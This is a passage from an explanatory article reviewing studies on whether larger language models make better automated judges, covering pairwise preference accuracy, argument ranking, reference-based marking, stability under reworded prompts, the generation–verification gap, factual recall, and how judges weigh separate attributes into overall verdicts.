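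The scoring rule affects the smaller models' results most. It counts ties and unreadable verdicts as errors, because every test pair has a winner. On one source, which asks for the better of two summaries, Qwen3.5-4B scored 33.7%. That is far below the 50% expected from guessing, so the model probably gave a tie or an unreadable verdict on many pairs. The 9-billion model scored 50.1% on that source and the 27-billion model 67.2%. Without that source, the gain per doubling between 4 and 27 billion parameters falls from 2.5 points to about 1.6. Some of the apparent improvement in judgement over that range therefore comes from larger models giving usable answers more often. The drop after 27 billion has a different cause, because the 27-billion and 122-billion models gave definite verdicts on almost the same number of pairs.

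Average accuracy on the six sources with benchmark labels stays level from 27 billion parameters upwards. On the 11 sources with preference labels, it falls by 2.4 points between 27 and 122 billion. About two-thirds of that fall comes from MT-Bench, a set of human votes on chatbot answers, and WebGPT, a set of comparisons between answers written with the help of web searches. On MT-Bench, accuracy fell from 62.6% to 50.6%. The 2-billion model scored 65.0% on the same pairs, so these scores are hard to read as a measure of ability. When Cao and colleagues recombined the large models' judgements of separate qualities to fit the labels, accuracy on MT-Bench rose to about 80%, so those judgements already contained most of the information needed to predict the labels.

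If we leave out both sources, the three largest models score 71.4%, 70.8% and 70.8%, a difference small enough to be chance. The decline therefore depends on those two sources, but accuracy still doesn't improve with size among these models. On these data, running the 397-billion-parameter model instead of the 27-billion one gives no better verdicts. Showing that judging stops improving with size in general would require a dense model well above 27 billion parameters, which the Qwen3.5 series doesn't have.

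### Other families on the same pairs

The other same-family comparisons in Cao and colleagues' data give a mixed picture:

| Smaller model | Larger model | Accuracy | Gain per doubling of total (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B | 58.7% → 64.5% | 5.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 64.5% → 65.3% | 0.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (291B) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (1.7T) | 67.2% → 69.8% | 1.0 |
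| Llama-4-Scout (109B) | Llama-4-Maverick (400B) | 66.9% → 67.5% | 0.3 |

The three smaller DeepSeek models follow the Qwen3.5 pattern of a large gain followed by a small one, though their accuracy levels off sooner. The two V4 models do not fit this pattern, because V4-Pro beat V4-Flash by a clear 2.6 points at sizes where Qwen3.5 had no clear gain. V4-Pro led by 2.1 points on the benchmark-labelled sources and 2.7 on the preference-labelled ones.

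Comparing Llama 4 Scout with Llama 4 Maverick is the cleanest test of what total parameters add, because both models use 17 billion parameters for each token. Maverick's overall lead of 0.6 points could be chance, but it averaged about 4 points higher on the benchmark-labelled sources and slightly lower on the preference-labelled ones.

Gemma 4 allows the opposite comparison, between two models with similar total parameter counts but very different active counts. Gemma-4-26B-A4B uses about 4 billion parameters per token and scored 69.2%, while the dense Gemma-4-31B scored 71.6%. The dense model uses roughly eight times as many active parameters, but its 2.4-point lead is about what a single doubling adds in the middle of the Qwen3.5 curve. If judging skill depended only on active parameters, the lead should have been closer to the gain from three doublings. Total parameters also seem to affect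 judging skill in this family, unlike in the largest Qwen3.5 model.

Kimi-K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, scored highest in the study, at 72.7%. Gemma-4-31B has about one-ninetieth as many parameters and came within 1.1 points. The models come from different developers, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size, but it shows that a buyer who chooses the smaller model loses little accuracy. Kimi-K3 led by 2.4 points on the benchmark-labelled sources and by 0.5 on the preference-labelled ones.

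A new model generation can matter more than any of these differences. Gemma-3-27B scored 67.2%, which is 4.4 points higher than its predecessor, with hardly any more parameters.

### Ranking arguments

Ocampo and colleagues tested 12 open-weight models from 7 to 104 billion parameters on argument quality, including dense models of 70 billion parameters and more. Each model compared pairs of arguments on the same debate topic and decided which was better in one of three respects. Logical quality is whether the premises are acceptable, relevant and sufficient for the conclusion. Rhetorical quality is how well the argument would persuade its audience, and dialectical quality is how far it helps to settle the disagreement. The researchers tried a plain prompt, a prompt with three worked examples from the same topic, and a prompt that listed finer criteria for the model to think through. Crowd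 workers provided the reference labels, with only one worker judging each pair.

The best judge was a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model given worked examples, with a reported kappa of 0.493. This can't be read as moderate agreement, because the study's kappas are not ordinary chance-corrected ones. A judge that always answers A should get a kappa of zero, but here it gets about 0.43, and random answers get 0.286. The raw agreement rates are easier to interpret. Choosing between A, B and tie, the Llama model gave the same answer as the crowd worker on 52.9% of pairs, against 46.9% for always answering A. If the model used the three answers about as often as the workers did, its ordinary kappa would be around 0.2.

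A better guide is how well each judge's final ranking of the arguments matched the human ranking, because a judge cannot earn a high correlation there by favouring one position. The table gives each model's best result across the three prompts:

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model | Reported kappa | Spearman correlation with human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 8B | 70B | 0.424 → 0.493 | 0.26 → 0.48 |
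| Qwen2.5 | 7B | 72B | 0.456 → 0.467 | 0.36 → 0.47 |
| Command-R | 7B | 104B | 0.417 → 0.428 | 0.36 → 0.38 |
| Olmo 2 | 7B | 32B | 0.401 → 0.402 | 0.00 → 0.38 |

Measured by kappa, only Llama seems to gain much from size. The correlations show a large gain for Llama and Olmo, a moderate one for Qwen2.5 and almost none for Command-R, even though the larger Command-R model has 15 times as many parameters as the smaller one. The kappas are misleading. For example, the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter Olmo 2 models had the same kappa, but the smaller model chose argument B so often that its ranking bore no relation to the human one, while the larger model's ranking matched it reasonably well.

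The pattern is even less regular in the Mistral family. The 7-billion-parameter model reached a correlation of 0.23 and the much larger Mixtral-8x22B reached 0.27, but the 22-billion-parameter model between them, which also favoured B, had a correlation slightly below zero.

In some families, larger models handled longer prompts better. Adding worked examples lowered the 8-billion-parameter Llama's correlation from 0.26 to 0.16, and adding the list of finer criteria instead lowered it to 0.06. The 70-billion-parameter model improved slightly, from 0.44 to 0.48 with the examples and to 0.47 with the criteria. Worked examples also hurt the smaller Command-R model and slightly helped the larger one, but Qwen2.5 showed the opposite pattern.

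Ocampo and colleagues ran every comparison three times, and the labels differed between runs in fewer than 7.75% of cases. The smaller models were less accurate but tended to be more stable. A judge that keeps choosing the text in the same position will produce very consistent labels, so stability alone is a poor reason to trust a small model.

### Marking answers against a reference

With a more definite task, Han and colleagues found more consistent gains from size, up to a point. Their 54 judges included 43 open-weight models from 1 to 405 billion parameters. Each judge marked responses against a correct answer, on a three-step scale like the annotators'. It did this twice, with two prompts that presented the correct answer and the response in different orders, and the researchers averaged the two ratings. The questions came from six datasets, including reading comprehension, technical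 support and company documents. The table shows each model's average kappa with the three human annotators:

| Family | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1B: 0.560 | 12B: 0.686 | 27B: 0.812 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7B: 0.532 | 32B: 0.753 | 72B: 0.785 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B: 0.730 | 70B: 0.798 | 405B: 0.790 |
| Mixtral | 8x7B: 0.754 | – | 8x22B: 0.813 |
| GPT-OSS | 20B: 0.765 | – | 120B: 0.756 |
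| Llama 4 | Scout (109B): 0.768 | – | Maverick (400B): 0.712 |

Gemma 3 gained 0.126 between 12 and 27 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 was still improving slightly between 32 and 72 billion. Han and colleagues conclude from their overall results that training matters more than parameter count. This holds for comparisons between developers, where the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 beat the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 by almost 0.2, but it poorly describes the first four families, where the smallest model is well behind the best.

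The Llama 3.1 row provides the comparison that the Qwen3.5 series lacks, because the 405-billion-parameter Llama model is dense. It did no better than the 70-billion-parameter model, but both were already about as good as this test can show. The human standard was a kappa of 0.801, and a judge cannot agree much more closely than that with three people who disagree among themselves.

It can agree slightly more closely, by siding with the majority more reliably than any individual annotator does. To pick out such judges, Han and colleagues measured how far a model's kappa lay from the human average, in units of the spread among the human kappas:

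$$z = \frac{\kappa_{\text{judge}} - \mu_{\text{human}}}{\sigma_{\text{human}}}$$

Four models, including Gemma 3 27B and Mixtral-8x22B, scored more than one unit above the human average. The researchers leave open whether such judges are more reliable than people or miss subtleties that people reasonably disagree about. The highest kappa in the study was 0.813, only slightly above the 0.798 reached by the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

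The same row is further complicated because four of the judges had also written the responses under assessment, including the 8-billion and 70-billion Llama 3.1 models but not the 405-billion one. Any leniency towards their own answers would have affected their kappas, although the judges were given the correct answer, which leaves less room for favouritism than an open-ended comparison would.

The ceiling doesn't explain the last two rows of the table, where the larger model scored lower than the smaller one. Both GPT-OSS models and both Llama 4 models scored below the human level, so the larger ones had room to improve. The drop was substantial for Llama 4, and it moved Maverick, the larger model, out of the group that Han and colleagues class as human-like.

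### Stability when the instruction is reworded

A larger judge might also be more consistent, even where it is no more accurate. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested whether 25 judges gave the same verdict when the instruction was reworded without changing its meaning, for example from "Is this statement factually correct?" to "Is the following statement accurate?" Its 880 items cover four tasks: checking a fact, scoring a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, choosing the more relevant of two passages, and choosing the response that people preferred.

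Judges sometimes change their verdict even when the prompt is identical, so the researchers also repeated each prompt unchanged. They define the cost of rewording as

$$\Delta \text{JSS} = \text{JSS}_{\text{para}} - \text{JSS}_{\text{rep}}$$

where $\text{JSS}_{\text{para}}$ is the share of items on which the judge gives the same verdict under two wordings, and $\text{JSS}_{\text{rep}}$ is the share on which it gives the same verdict to the same prompt twice. A value of −0.05 means that rewording loses five percentage points of agreement beyond the judge's own noise.

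Three sizes of Qwen3 provide a same-family test. In each cell below, the figures are for the 8-billion, 14-billion and 32-billion models in that order:

| Task | Same verdict, reworded prompt | Same verdict, identical prompt | Cost of rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 0.85, 0.89, 0.95 | 0.91, 0.93, 1.00 | −0.060, −0.042, −0.044 |
| Coherence | 0.56, 0.58, 0.70 | 0.73, 0.78, 0.98 | −0.168, −0.204, −0.272 |
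| Relevance | 0.87, 0.93, 0.95 | 0.91, 0.96, 0.99 | −0.032, −0.004, −0.036 |
| Preference | 0.77, 0.87, 0.95 | 0.83, 0.91, 1.00 | −0.065, −0.050, −0.027 |

(The first two columns do not always subtract exactly to the third, which uses only one order of the texts in the paired tasks.)

Bellibatlu and colleagues conclude from the last column that parameter count does not predict stability within this family. The 14-billion model lost the least agreement on relevance. The largest model appears to lose the most on coherence, but this comparison is unreliable because a judge that already contradicts itself on a quarter of identical prompts has less agreement left to lose, so its loss looks small. The researchers therefore do not interpret results where agreement on identical prompts is below 0.90, which excludes the two smaller models on coherence and the smallest on preference.

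The first two columns improve with size on every task. Someone who wants to know whether rewording a prompt will change the verdict, for any reason, cares about total agreement, which rose from 77% to 95% on preference. Part of that gain comes from following the answer format, because the 8-billion-parameter model gave a malformed answer 11.2% of the time, the 14-billion model 6.4% and the 32-billion model never. The Qwen Team also trained the 32-billion model differently from the two smaller ones, so the gain may not be due to size alone.

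One comparison in the same data shows the opposite, even after the correction for noise. Llama-4-Maverick lost less to rewording than Llama-4-Scout on all four tasks, for instance 0.22 against 0.33 on coherence and 0.06 against 0.13 on preference. Both models repeated their own judgements on at least 93% of identical prompts, so these figures are comparable, but the ranges of uncertainty overlap on each task.

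### Where the studies agree

Most of the gains that recur across these studies come below about 30 billion parameters. In that range, Qwen3.5, the distilled DeepSeek models and Gemma 3 all improved as judges with size, and Olmo 2 improved at ranking arguments. Above it, the result depends on the family. Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek V4 kept improving, while the largest Llama 3.1, Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS models did no better than smaller relatives. The result also depends on the measure. Across the three studies that tested the Llama 4 pair, Maverick matched Scout at choosing the better response, did worse at marking answers against a reference, and was more stable under rewording.

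Accuracy often differs as much between developers as between model sizes. Among the judges of 24 to 32 billion parameters that Cao and colleagues tested, accuracy ranged from 65.2% to 71.6%. This 6.4-point difference is almost as large as Qwen3.5's gain from 4 to 27 billion parameters, and a user can gain that much by choosing a better model of similar size.

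## Finding errors: where larger models keep improving

In Cao and colleagues' data, some of the gains from size, such as Llama-4-Maverick's lead over Llama-4-Scout, appeared only on pairs with benchmark labels. Those labels are more likely to depend on a mistake in one of the responses, such as a wrong sum or a false date. To catch the mistake, a judge has to know the fact or redo the reasoning, and larger models are generally better at both.

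### One wrong answer, two judges

Suppose a user asks: "A tank holds 240 litres of water. A pump removes a third of it, then a quarter of what is left. How much remains?" A model replies:

> A third of 240 litres is 80 litres, and a quarter is 60 litres. The pump therefore removes 140 litres in total, which leaves 100 litres in the tank.

The reply reads well and its arithmetic is correct, but it takes a quarter of the full tank instead of a quarter of the remaining 160 litres. The pump removes 80 litres and then 40, which leaves 120.

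A judge that can solve the problem calculates 120 and compares this with the reply's answer of 100. It then looks for where the two solutions first differ and rejects the reply.

A judge that can't solve the problem may go wrong in two ways. It may repeat the reply's misreading of the question, get 100 itself, and treat the match as confirmation. It would then also reject a correct reply of 120, so it would do worse than chance at choosing between the two. Or it may reach no answer of its own and go by how the text reads, in which case it would find nothing wrong because the arithmetic is tidy.

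Real judges seem to work in much this way. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examined the reasoning that judges wrote before their verdicts and found that they tend to solve the problem themselves and compare their solution with the one they are judging. The judges' own solutions were wrong more often on harder problems. On the problems that the researchers class as hard, 39.1% of the rejections of correct answers came with a mistake in the judge's own solution.

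Judges don't always have to solve the whole problem, though. You can check a completed sudoku just by confirming that no digit repeats in any row, column or box, which is much easier than filling in the grid.

### The generation–verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this difference into a quantity that can be measured. One model, the generator $f$, writes many answers to each question. Another, the verifier $g$, scores them, and the low-scoring answers are thrown away. The generation–verification gap is the resulting improvement in the average quality of the answers:

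$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J(f[w(\hat{u}_g)]) - J(f)$$

Here $J(f)$ is the average quality of the generator's answers, which on a maths test is the share that are correct. The verifier gives each answer a score, $\hat{u}_g$, and $w$ turns that score into a weight. In the simplest case, the weight is 1 for answers that score above a threshold and 0 for the rest, and $J(f[w(\hat{u}_g)])$ is then the average quality of the answers that remain. When the generator and the verifier are the same model, the gap measures how much the model gains by checking its own work.

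A verifier that accepts every answer, or accepts answers at random, has a gap of zero. A verifier that makes the mistake in the tank problem has a negative gap on that problem, because it keeps the wrong answers and discards the right ones.

The plain gap makes strong generators look bad, since a model that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one point. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the room for improvement and then averages over the questions:

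$$\text{gap}_{\text{rel}}(f,g) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim f[w(\hat{u}_g)]}[u(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim f}[u(x,y)]}{U_{\max} - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim f}[u(x,y)]}\right]$$

Here $x$ is a question, $y$ an answer, $u$ the true quality of the answer and $U_{\max}$ the highest quality possible. Suppose 60% of a model's attempts at a question are correct, and 70% of the attempts it accepts are correct. The gap is 10 points out of a possible 40, so the relative gap is 25%. The relative gap would be the same if 90% of all attempts and 92.5% of accepted attempts were correct.

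Song and colleagues measured both on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, with 128 answers per question. They used base models, which have had no training as assistants, and tried several ways of getting a verdict. They report that the smallest models had a gap of zero or below with nearly every method. The clearest case is the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen1.5, which solved 11% of the problems and gained almost nothing by checking. The Qwen2 model of the same size gained up to 4.6 points with one method, but less than 1 point when it had to reason before giving a score.

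With some methods the relative gap grew steadily with size. These are the results when each model reasoned about an answer, scored it from 1 to 10, and kept the answers that reached 8:

| Family | Relative gap on GSM8K, by parameter count |
|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 | 0.5B: −0.1%, 1.8B: 3.1%, 4B: 6.9%, 7B: 5.5%, 14B: 8.0%, 32B: 8.4%, 72B: 15.0% |
| Qwen2 | 0.5B: 1.6%, 1.5B: 10.0%, 7B: 13.7%, 72B: 14.3% |
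| Llama 2 | 7B: 0.4%, 13B: 1.8%, 70B: 12.2% |
| Yi-1.5 | 6B: 6.6%, 9B: 14.3%, 34B: 16.7% |

Song and colleagues conjecture that the relative gap rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute, at a different rate in each model family. Within a family, each doubling of compute would then add the same amount to the relative gap. The plain gap showed no such trend. Compute depends on training data as well as parameter count, so the conjecture is not purely about size.

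The trend also depended on the method. When the verdict was the probability that the model assigned to the word "Correct", the 14-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 had a relative gap of −15.5% at one threshold. A bigger problem for anyone choosing a judge is that the trend often disappeared in models trained to follow instructions, the kind usually used as prompted judges. It held for the chat versions of Llama 2, of which there are only three, but not for those of Qwen1.5 or Qwen2.5.

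When a model checks its own output, changing its size changes both the generator and the verifier. To separate the two effects, Song and colleagues also paired different sizes of Llama 2 and Qwen2. The gap grew when only the verifier got larger. It shrank when only the generator did, because stronger models make mistakes that are harder to spot.

### Later work on checking reasoning

The trend in self-checking is less clear in newer models. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models and found that Qwen3 and DeepSeek reasoning models gained very little from checking their own answers, probably because they had already checked them while writing them. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Qwen3 and DeepSeek were most useful when they checked answers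 from a different model family, so a small gain from self-checking doesn't mean that a model is a poor judge of other models' work.

Lu and colleagues found that, within model families, larger models judged more accurately and wrongly rejected fewer correct answers. But larger models did not reliably accept fewer incorrect answers, and they often accepted more when the judge and the writer came from the same family. So part of the gain in accuracy comes from recognising correct answers, which is less useful to someone who wants a judge to find errors.

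*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's verdicts are good enough to train on. Gemma 3 models solved logic puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth, then judged their own solutions. The researchers trained each model to prefer the solutions it had accepted over those it had rejected. In a second version, the model gave itself feedback and revised its rejected solutions. A third version used the true answers instead of the model's verdicts.

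| Model | Before training | Own verdicts (best threshold) | Own verdicts and revision | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% |

The 1-billion-parameter model's verdicts produced about an eighth of the improvement that the true answers did. The share was about three-fifths for both the 4-billion and 12-billion models, so tripling the size made simple verdicts no clearly more useful. For revision, the share rose from 72% to 87%. But the 12-billion model had only six points to gain, so small random differences in accuracy would change its share considerably.

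The puzzles have a single answer that can be checked exactly. When Qi and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model on a broad set of reasoning problems, many without such answers, its score on a competition-maths test rose by only 1.6 points. They suspect that its verdicts were less reliable on open-ended solutions, but they could not rule out that the change in training problems also affected the result.

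### Knowing the fact

Reasoning alone helps a judge less with factual questions than with puzzles. If a reply gives the wrong year for a treaty, the judge can't detect the mistake unless it knows the right year or something that conflicts with the one given. Song and colleagues tested this on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people had typed into a search engine. Qwen2 models answered 6.5% of the questions correctly at 0.5 billion parameters and 41.5% at 72 billion, but checking their own answers improved accuracy by less than one percentage point at every size. Lu and colleagues also found that checking helped less on tests of knowledge than on maths and logic.

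Larger models do, however, remember more facts, which is a likely source of their advantage as judges. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Predictable Confabulations*, using 16 dense models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, with 1 to 405 billion parameters. They asked each model to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. An automated system checked the references against publication databases, and each reference received a score from 0 to 1 for being real, accurate and relevant.

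The average score rose linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count, which explained 79% of the variation between models ($R^2 = 0.794$). Llama models were consistently above the line fitted to all models, and Gemma and Qwen models were below it, so a smaller Llama could score as high as a larger Qwen. Scores for models of the same size sometimes differed by as much as 0.23.

For individual topics, Smith and colleagues fitted a curve that also takes account of how much has been written on the subject:

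$$\text{quality} = \sigma(1.48 \log_{10} P + 0.46 \log_{10} S - 5.19)$$

$P$ is the parameter count in billions, $S$ is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Doubling the parameters adds 0.45 to the expression in brackets, which raises quality by about 0.11 in the steep middle of the curve and by much less near either end. Having ten times as many works on the topic adds 0.46 to the same expression.

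Size therefore helps most with facts that a model may or may not recall. Among the references that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 recalled correctly, the median paper had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. Both models may catch a false claim about a famous paper, but the larger model is more likely to catch one about a less famous paper. Even very large models have gaps in what they recall. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion total parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with only 32 publications.

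Across 28 models that included mixtures of experts, recall also tracked total parameter count fairly well ($R^2 = 0.712$). This could explain why Maverick beat Scout on benchmark-labelled pairs, since it has far more total parameters but the same number active. It could also help explain why Maverick had no such advantage when Han and colleagues supplied the correct answer, since extra knowledge is of little use there. But the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 was no better than the 27-billion one on benchmark-labelled pairs, so any greater recall it had did not make it a better judge on those pairs.

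The link from recall to judging is still an inference. Smith and colleagues studied only scholarly references, and they compared existing models, which differed in training data as well as size. Judging is also easier than recall, because the claim is already in front of the model. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught invented facts to eight models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. The models could tell true statements of a fact from false ones before they could state it. The larger model in each family learned faster and kept more of its ability to recognise the facts after further training on unrelated material.

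The same pattern appears in deployed models. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right 50% of the time. When shown a score, it accepted correct ones 80% of the time and rejected wrong ones 88% of the time. Davidson and colleagues supplied the false statements in this test. Song and colleagues, who found that models gain nothing by checking their own factual answers, used the models' own mistakes. A model is presumably more likely to accept its own mistakes, which would explain why the two findings seem to conflict.

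Smaller versions of GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 remained better at accepting true statements than at rejecting false ones. A judge with this weakness will miss errors. In the experiment with invented facts, models of both sizes had trouble with outdated facts. After Davidson and colleagues retrained the models on a changed version of a fact, the models gave the new answer when asked but still accepted the old one as true.

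If judges miss errors because they lack knowledge, supplying that knowledge should help. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports that three judges' F1 scores rose from 0.19–0.22 without the source material to 0.34–0.48 with it. F1 combines the share of flagged errors that are real with the share of real errors that get flagged.

### Better solvers are usually better judges

If judges catch errors by solving the problem or knowing the fact, the models that answer best should also judge best. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families on maths (MATH500), general knowledge (MMLU) and programming (MBPP+). Each model answered the questions and then compared its answers with those of seven other models. The researchers counted only pairs in which exactly one answer was correct, and showed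 each pair in both orders.

Accuracy as a judge rose with accuracy as a solver. The correlation was 0.80 on maths, 0.71 on knowledge and 0.90 on programming. It also generally rose with size within a family:

| Judge | Maths | Knowledge | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.1% | 47.3% | 49.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.7% | 60.6% | 69.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 73.8% | 72.4% | 73.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 90.6% | 76.2% | 74.8% |
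| Qwen2.5-72B | 92.4% | 78.1% | 76.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.9% | 55.9% | 52.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 78.2% | 70.1% | 65.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 66.8% | 51.2% | 63.5% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 71.4% | 52.7% | 59.9% |

On maths and programming, Qwen2.5 improved most between 3 and 7 billion parameters, and by only about two points on each between 32 and 72 billion. The 14-billion model was worse than the 7-billion one at maths, and the larger Gemma was worse than the smaller one at programming.

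These figures probably overstate the link between solving and judging, because one answer in every pair was the judge's own. Suppose a model solves 80% of the problems, its rival solves 40%, and their successes are independent. The model alone is right on 48% of the problems and the rival alone on 8%. If the model always chose its own answer when judging, it would be right on 48 of every 56 counted pairs, or 86%. If it solved 90% of the problems, it would score 93%. Its measured accuracy as a judge would rise with its accuracy as a solver, even though it never evaluated the answers.

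Zhou and colleagues largely avoid this problem. Each of their 15 models judged answers from all 15, so only a small share were its own. They tested the models on 4,444 problems in maths, knowledge and verbal reasoning, and scored each judge by averaging the share of correct answers it accepted and the share of wrong answers it rejected. These scores also rose strongly with the judge's ability to solve the problems. Lu and colleagues found that better solvers judged more accurately even when all the answers came from other model families. The link is therefore real, although Chen and colleagues' correlations are not a reliable measure of its strength.

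### When the judge cannot solve the problem

The link between solving and judging ability was strongest on problems of medium difficulty, which the models in Zhou and colleagues' study solved 40–50% of the time on average. Judging accuracy on these problems rose almost linearly with solving ability, with a correlation above 0.9. On hard problems, which the models solved 10–30% of the time, better solvers were barely better judges. Judging accuracy levelled off at around 65% on hard maths and was below chance on hard verbal reasoning.

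High average accuracy can hide this weakness. Qwen2.5-72B judged 92% of Chen and colleagues' maths pairs correctly, but when its own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer 86% of the time. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) found that judges of maths answers were right more than 95% of the time when both answers were correct and up to 80% of the time when only one was, but had difficulty recognising when both were wrong. Both answers are most likely to be wrong on hard problems, where the judge may well be wrong too.

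A judge's success at finding errors depends as much on the ability of the model that wrote the answer as on the difficulty of the problem. In Zhou and colleagues' maths tests, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by Qwen3-32B. Weak models tend to contradict themselves or make other visible errors, while strong models carry an early mistake through a consistent argument. On answers from strong models, GPT-4o filtered out errors only slightly better than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, and neither helped much. A larger judge may therefore find no more errors than its predecessor if the models it judges have also improved.

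### When there is no error to find

This argument applies only to texts that can be wrong. Chen and colleagues left out pairs in which both answers were correct, because a judge's choice would then depend on style. Davidson and colleagues treat the ability to recognise good writing as separate from checking facts or calculations, partly because its results are hard to measure objectively. Two replies to the tank problem may both reach 120 litres, one in a single line and the other with every step explained. A judge that can solve the problem can confirm that both are right, but solving it does not show which is better.

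## How separate qualities are weighed into an overall verdict

When both replies to the tank problem are correct, a judge has to decide whether brevity or explanation matters more. Cao and colleagues built their study around this kind of choice. They describe a judge as first comparing two texts on separate attributes, such as clarity, correctness and detail, and then weighing the differences to reach an overall verdict. Extra parameters could help with either step. A larger model might compare the texts' correctness more accurately, or give correctness a weight closer to the one people give it.

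### Same differences, different winners

The weighing step takes the form of a logistic model:

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \sigma\left(b + \sum_{k} w_k d_k\right)$$

Here $d_k$ is +1 if the judge finds more of attribute $k$ in text A, −1 if it finds more in text B, and 0 if it gives no clear answer. The weight $w_k$ is the importance of that attribute, $b$ is any leaning towards A that the attributes don't explain, and the logistic function $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability. Cao and colleagues found the weights that best predicted each judge's own overall choices from its answers on the 87 attributes. These weights describe how a judge behaves, whether or not the model computes such a sum internally.

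Suppose that A is the one-line reply to the tank problem and B is the reply that explains every step. Two judges see exactly the same differences but have different weights:

| Attribute | Difference | First judge's weight | Second judge's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0 (both correct) | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Conciseness | +1 (A is more concise) | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Explanatory depth | −1 (B explains more) | 0.5 | 1.6 |

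If $b$ is zero, the first judge's total is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0, which gives A a 73% chance of winning. The second judge's total is 0.4 − 1.6 = −1.2, which gives A a 23% chance. Neither judge has misread the texts. If A had given the wrong answer of 100 litres, correctness would have counted as −1, the totals would have been −2.0 and −4.2, and both judges would very likely have chosen B.

The same thing happened with a real pair of responses from the study, written for a user who asked for the best home workout routine. The first response explains that it depends on the person and suggests seeing a doctor or a trainer, while the second lists exercises. Of 19 judges, 8 preferred the first and 11 the second. Yet all 19 found the second more specific, and all 18 that answered consistently about insight found the first more insightful.

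### How far judges agree on the attributes

Cao and colleagues compared 19 judges two at a time, leaving out the two smallest because of their position bias. When two judges chose the same winner, they agreed on 91.9% of the attribute comparisons analysed. When they chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9%, against the 50% expected from random answers. Seven people who judged 23 hand-picked pairs also agreed more on attributes (92%) than on the overall choice (62%).

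Judges agree less on some of the attributes that most influence their choices. When they chose different winners, they agreed on factual accuracy in only 64.2% of comparisons, on final-answer correctness in 66.0% and on strategy quality in 68.4% (these figures include all 21 judges). They agreed on verbosity, which influences their choices much less, in more than 92%. Harmfulness is an exception, because it has a strong influence on their choices and they still agreed on it in 91.5% of comparisons.

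When two judges disagree about which response is factually accurate, often one of them has missed an error, and larger models are generally better at catching errors. Some disagreements over the winner therefore begin when the judges assess each quality, before they weigh the qualities against each other.

The influence could also run the other way, from the overall impression to the attributes. A judge that already prefers a response may be more likely to rate it as accurate. Educational researchers call this a halo effect. Sunkavalli (2026) measured it in *LLM Judges as Raters*, using language models that graded Brazilian school essays on five competencies. The measure was the correlation between a judge's scores for different competencies, after adjusting for essay quality and the judge's harshness. When six cheaper models scored each competency in a separate call instead of all five at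 once, the median correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16. Cao and colleagues also used a separate call for each attribute, which probably weakened any halo effect in their data but may not have removed it.

The 85.9% figure also depends on which answers the researchers counted. They kept a judge's answer about an attribute only if it named the same response in both orders. In pairs where two judges chose different winners, both had a usable answer for only 22% of the attribute comparisons. The researchers did not filter the overall verdicts this way, because each judge gave them only once.

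The contrast disappears without the filter. When Cao and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the first answer to each attribute question, agreement was 76.5% on attributes and 76.7% on the overall verdict. When they kept the filter but treated "no clear answer" as a third possible answer, average kappa was higher for overall verdicts (0.49) than for attributes (0.43). Judges often disagree about whether two texts differ on an attribute at all, and the headline figure leaves out those disagreements.

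*Autorubric* (2026), an independent comparison without this filter, found a similar level of agreement. It had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash check research reports against 931 separate criteria, and they agreed on 78.5% of the verdicts, a kappa of 0.53. Checking whether one report meets a criterion is a different task from comparing two responses, but the result suggests that agreement on individual qualities is moderate in ordinary use. This does not contradict the narrower finding of Cao and colleagues that when two judges both give a stable answer about an attribute, they usually give the same one, even if they prefer different responses.

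### Whether the weights really differ

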